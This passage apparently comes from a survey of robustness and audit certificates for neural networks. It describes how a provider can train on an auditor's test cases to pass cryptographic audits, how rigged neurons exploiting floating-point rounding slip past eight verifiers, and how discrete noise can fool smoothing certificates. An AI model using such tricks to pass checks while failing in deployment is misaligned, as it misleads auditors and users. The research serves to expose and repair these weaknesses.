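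A valid proof can mislead if it proves the wrong statement. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) study cryptographic certificates of accuracy, fairness and privacy. In their main example, an insurance company has to prove that its model decides the auditor's test cases accurately. If the company sees these cases before it commits to a model, it can train on them with their true labels and surround each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained honestly on this data gets every test case right and denies almost everything else.

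In experiments, such models passed audits with over 99% accuracy and then got less than 30% of fresh cases right, although the cryptography had worked as intended. Comparing the statistics of the training data with those of the audit data doesn't reliably expose the trick, because the company can add copies of the audit cases until the two look alike. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable.

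The problem of forged training data partly carries over to robustness certification. Forged data can't make a CROWN bound for a single image false, because the bound covers the whole perturbation set. But certified robust accuracy is an average over test images, so a provider that knew those images in advance could train a network to be robust around them and nowhere else. An auditor who sends queries from a public test set could be misled in the same way.

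The remedy is for the provider to commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh test data. The commitment also prevents the provider from switching networks after the audit if each later answer comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it, an assurance that ordinary queries don't provide.

### The network on paper and the program that runs

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. Users may reasonably expect a certificate to describe the program they are using, but most certificates describe an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers.

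Real programs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The 64-bit format gives 1 both times. A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the software library, the chip and even the number of pictures the program processes at once.

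Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to allow for rounding errors in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this is not enough, because the bounds are valid for the network's exact output and the program may compute a different one. Suppose a verifier using 32-bit numbers computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴. It gets exactly 2²⁴ + 2, so both of its bounds equal that number. A program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately gets 2²⁴, which is outside the bounds. The verifier is safe if it follows the program's order of operations, but that order may be unknown or vary from run to run.

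To show that this matters, Szász and colleagues modified an MNIST network by adding a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above. The result depends on the machine or software running the network, not on the input image, and it determines whether the neuron leaves the scores unchanged or shifts each one to the next class. The network's accuracy is 98.11% when the scores are unchanged and 0.11% when they are shifted.

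One type of rigged network reacts to the precision of the numbers, and three others react to the order of addition. In the hardest of these, the neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a number so large that adding 1 to it leaves it unchanged after rounding, then subtracts that number. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the large number comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which triggers the shift.

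Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers on 100 test pictures. In the table, "found" means that the verifier refused to certify any of them.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |

β-CROWN is the method behind α,β-CROWN, which made no detected errors in VNN-COMP 2025. The developers of DeepPoly and DeepZ had designed them to be sound for floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder network to luck, because no theorem guarantees them.

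These networks are artificial, and none of the eight combinations of library, processor and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the hardest one. Anyone who can inspect the weights can easily spot the huge ones, though an attacker could spread them over several layers. The researchers don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect that one would need a program with a fixed order of operations and exact knowledge of how it rounds.

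### Rounding in networks nobody has rigged

Rounding can also invalidate certificates for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested Tobler and colleagues' certifier, whose code comes with a formal proof of correctness. On all three networks tested, Murray found pairs of inputs with different labels where the second input lay within the radius certified for the first. With 32-bit numbers the radii were far too small to matter in practice, but with 16-bit numbers some were large enough to matter.

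Where the usual test requires only a margin above Lε, Murray's version requires

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is the margin that the program computes, E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original picture, and E₂ limits it at every other picture within ε. The certifier works out these limits layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly as much as it can stretch an input. It also adds new error, which grows with the number of inputs and the size of their values. Murray checked the main results with Rocq, a proof assistant.

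The new test rejected all the false certificates Murray had constructed. The table shows how many of the 10,000 standard test pictures the new test still certified, using 32-bit numbers.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% |

Much of the loss in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from worst-case bounds on rounding error that are larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, a certifier can also run each test image in 64-bit arithmetic and measure most of the error there directly. With this change, accounting for rounding lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.0% to 25.6%.

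The method doesn't yet work with 16-bit numbers, which many large networks use. Its bounds become useless when the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the relative rounding error, approaches 1. In float16, the relative error can be 1/2,048, so the product exceeds 1 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Even on the smaller MNIST images, the method certified nothing in float16. It also covers only fully connected ReLU networks, because sigmoid and tanh add their own rounding errors. Calculating the bounds requires access to the network's weights.

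### Whether queries avoid the problem

A query runs the deployed program, so the answer includes the effects of rounding and any step that resizes or converts the picture. All eight verifiers missed the network whose behaviour depends on numerical precision, but a few queries on an affected machine would have exposed it because it mislabelled almost every picture. Smoothing benefits in particular because the certifier doesn't need to analyse the rounding inside the base classifier.

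However, the answers describe only the version, hardware and settings that produced them. Szász and colleagues ran the easiest of their order-sensitive networks in PyTorch on a graphics processor. Its accuracy was 0.11% on pictures sent one at a time and 98.11% on pictures sent in batches of ten. A certifier that samples thousands of inputs would normally send them in batches, so it could certify this network for a customer who sends single pictures and gets wrong answers. None of the eight white-box verifiers certified the same network. A smoothed classifier avoids this failure only if it takes its votes under the same conditions as the certifier did.

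Query-based methods that rely on a Lipschitz constant must also account for rounding, which makes a smooth function change in tiny steps. A constant that is correct for the ideal network can therefore be slightly wrong for the program that implements it. Murray's error terms correct for this, but calculating them requires the weights.

A smoothing certificate can also be wrong because of computer arithmetic. The theorem assumes noise that can take any real value, but a computer draws noise from a finite set of values. Suppose every noise value is a multiple of some tiny step, and so is the brightness of one pixel in the original picture. An attacker shifts that pixel by half a step. If the additions are exact, the pixel is a multiple of the step in every noisy copy of the original and in no noisy copy of the altered picture. A base classifier that checks for this could label every copy of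 the original "8" and every copy of the altered picture "3". The certifier would count 100,000 votes out of 100,000 for "8" and issue the largest possible radius, even though an invisible change reverses the vote.

True Gaussian noise rules this out, because the probability of hitting an exact multiple of the step is zero for either picture. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a check, but the theorem's guarantee covers any base classifier, including a malicious one. One repair is to accept only pictures with the usual 256 brightness levels and draw the noise from a fine grid that contains those levels, so both sets of noisy copies lie on the same grid. The radius then needs a proof for discrete noise instead of Gaussian noise.
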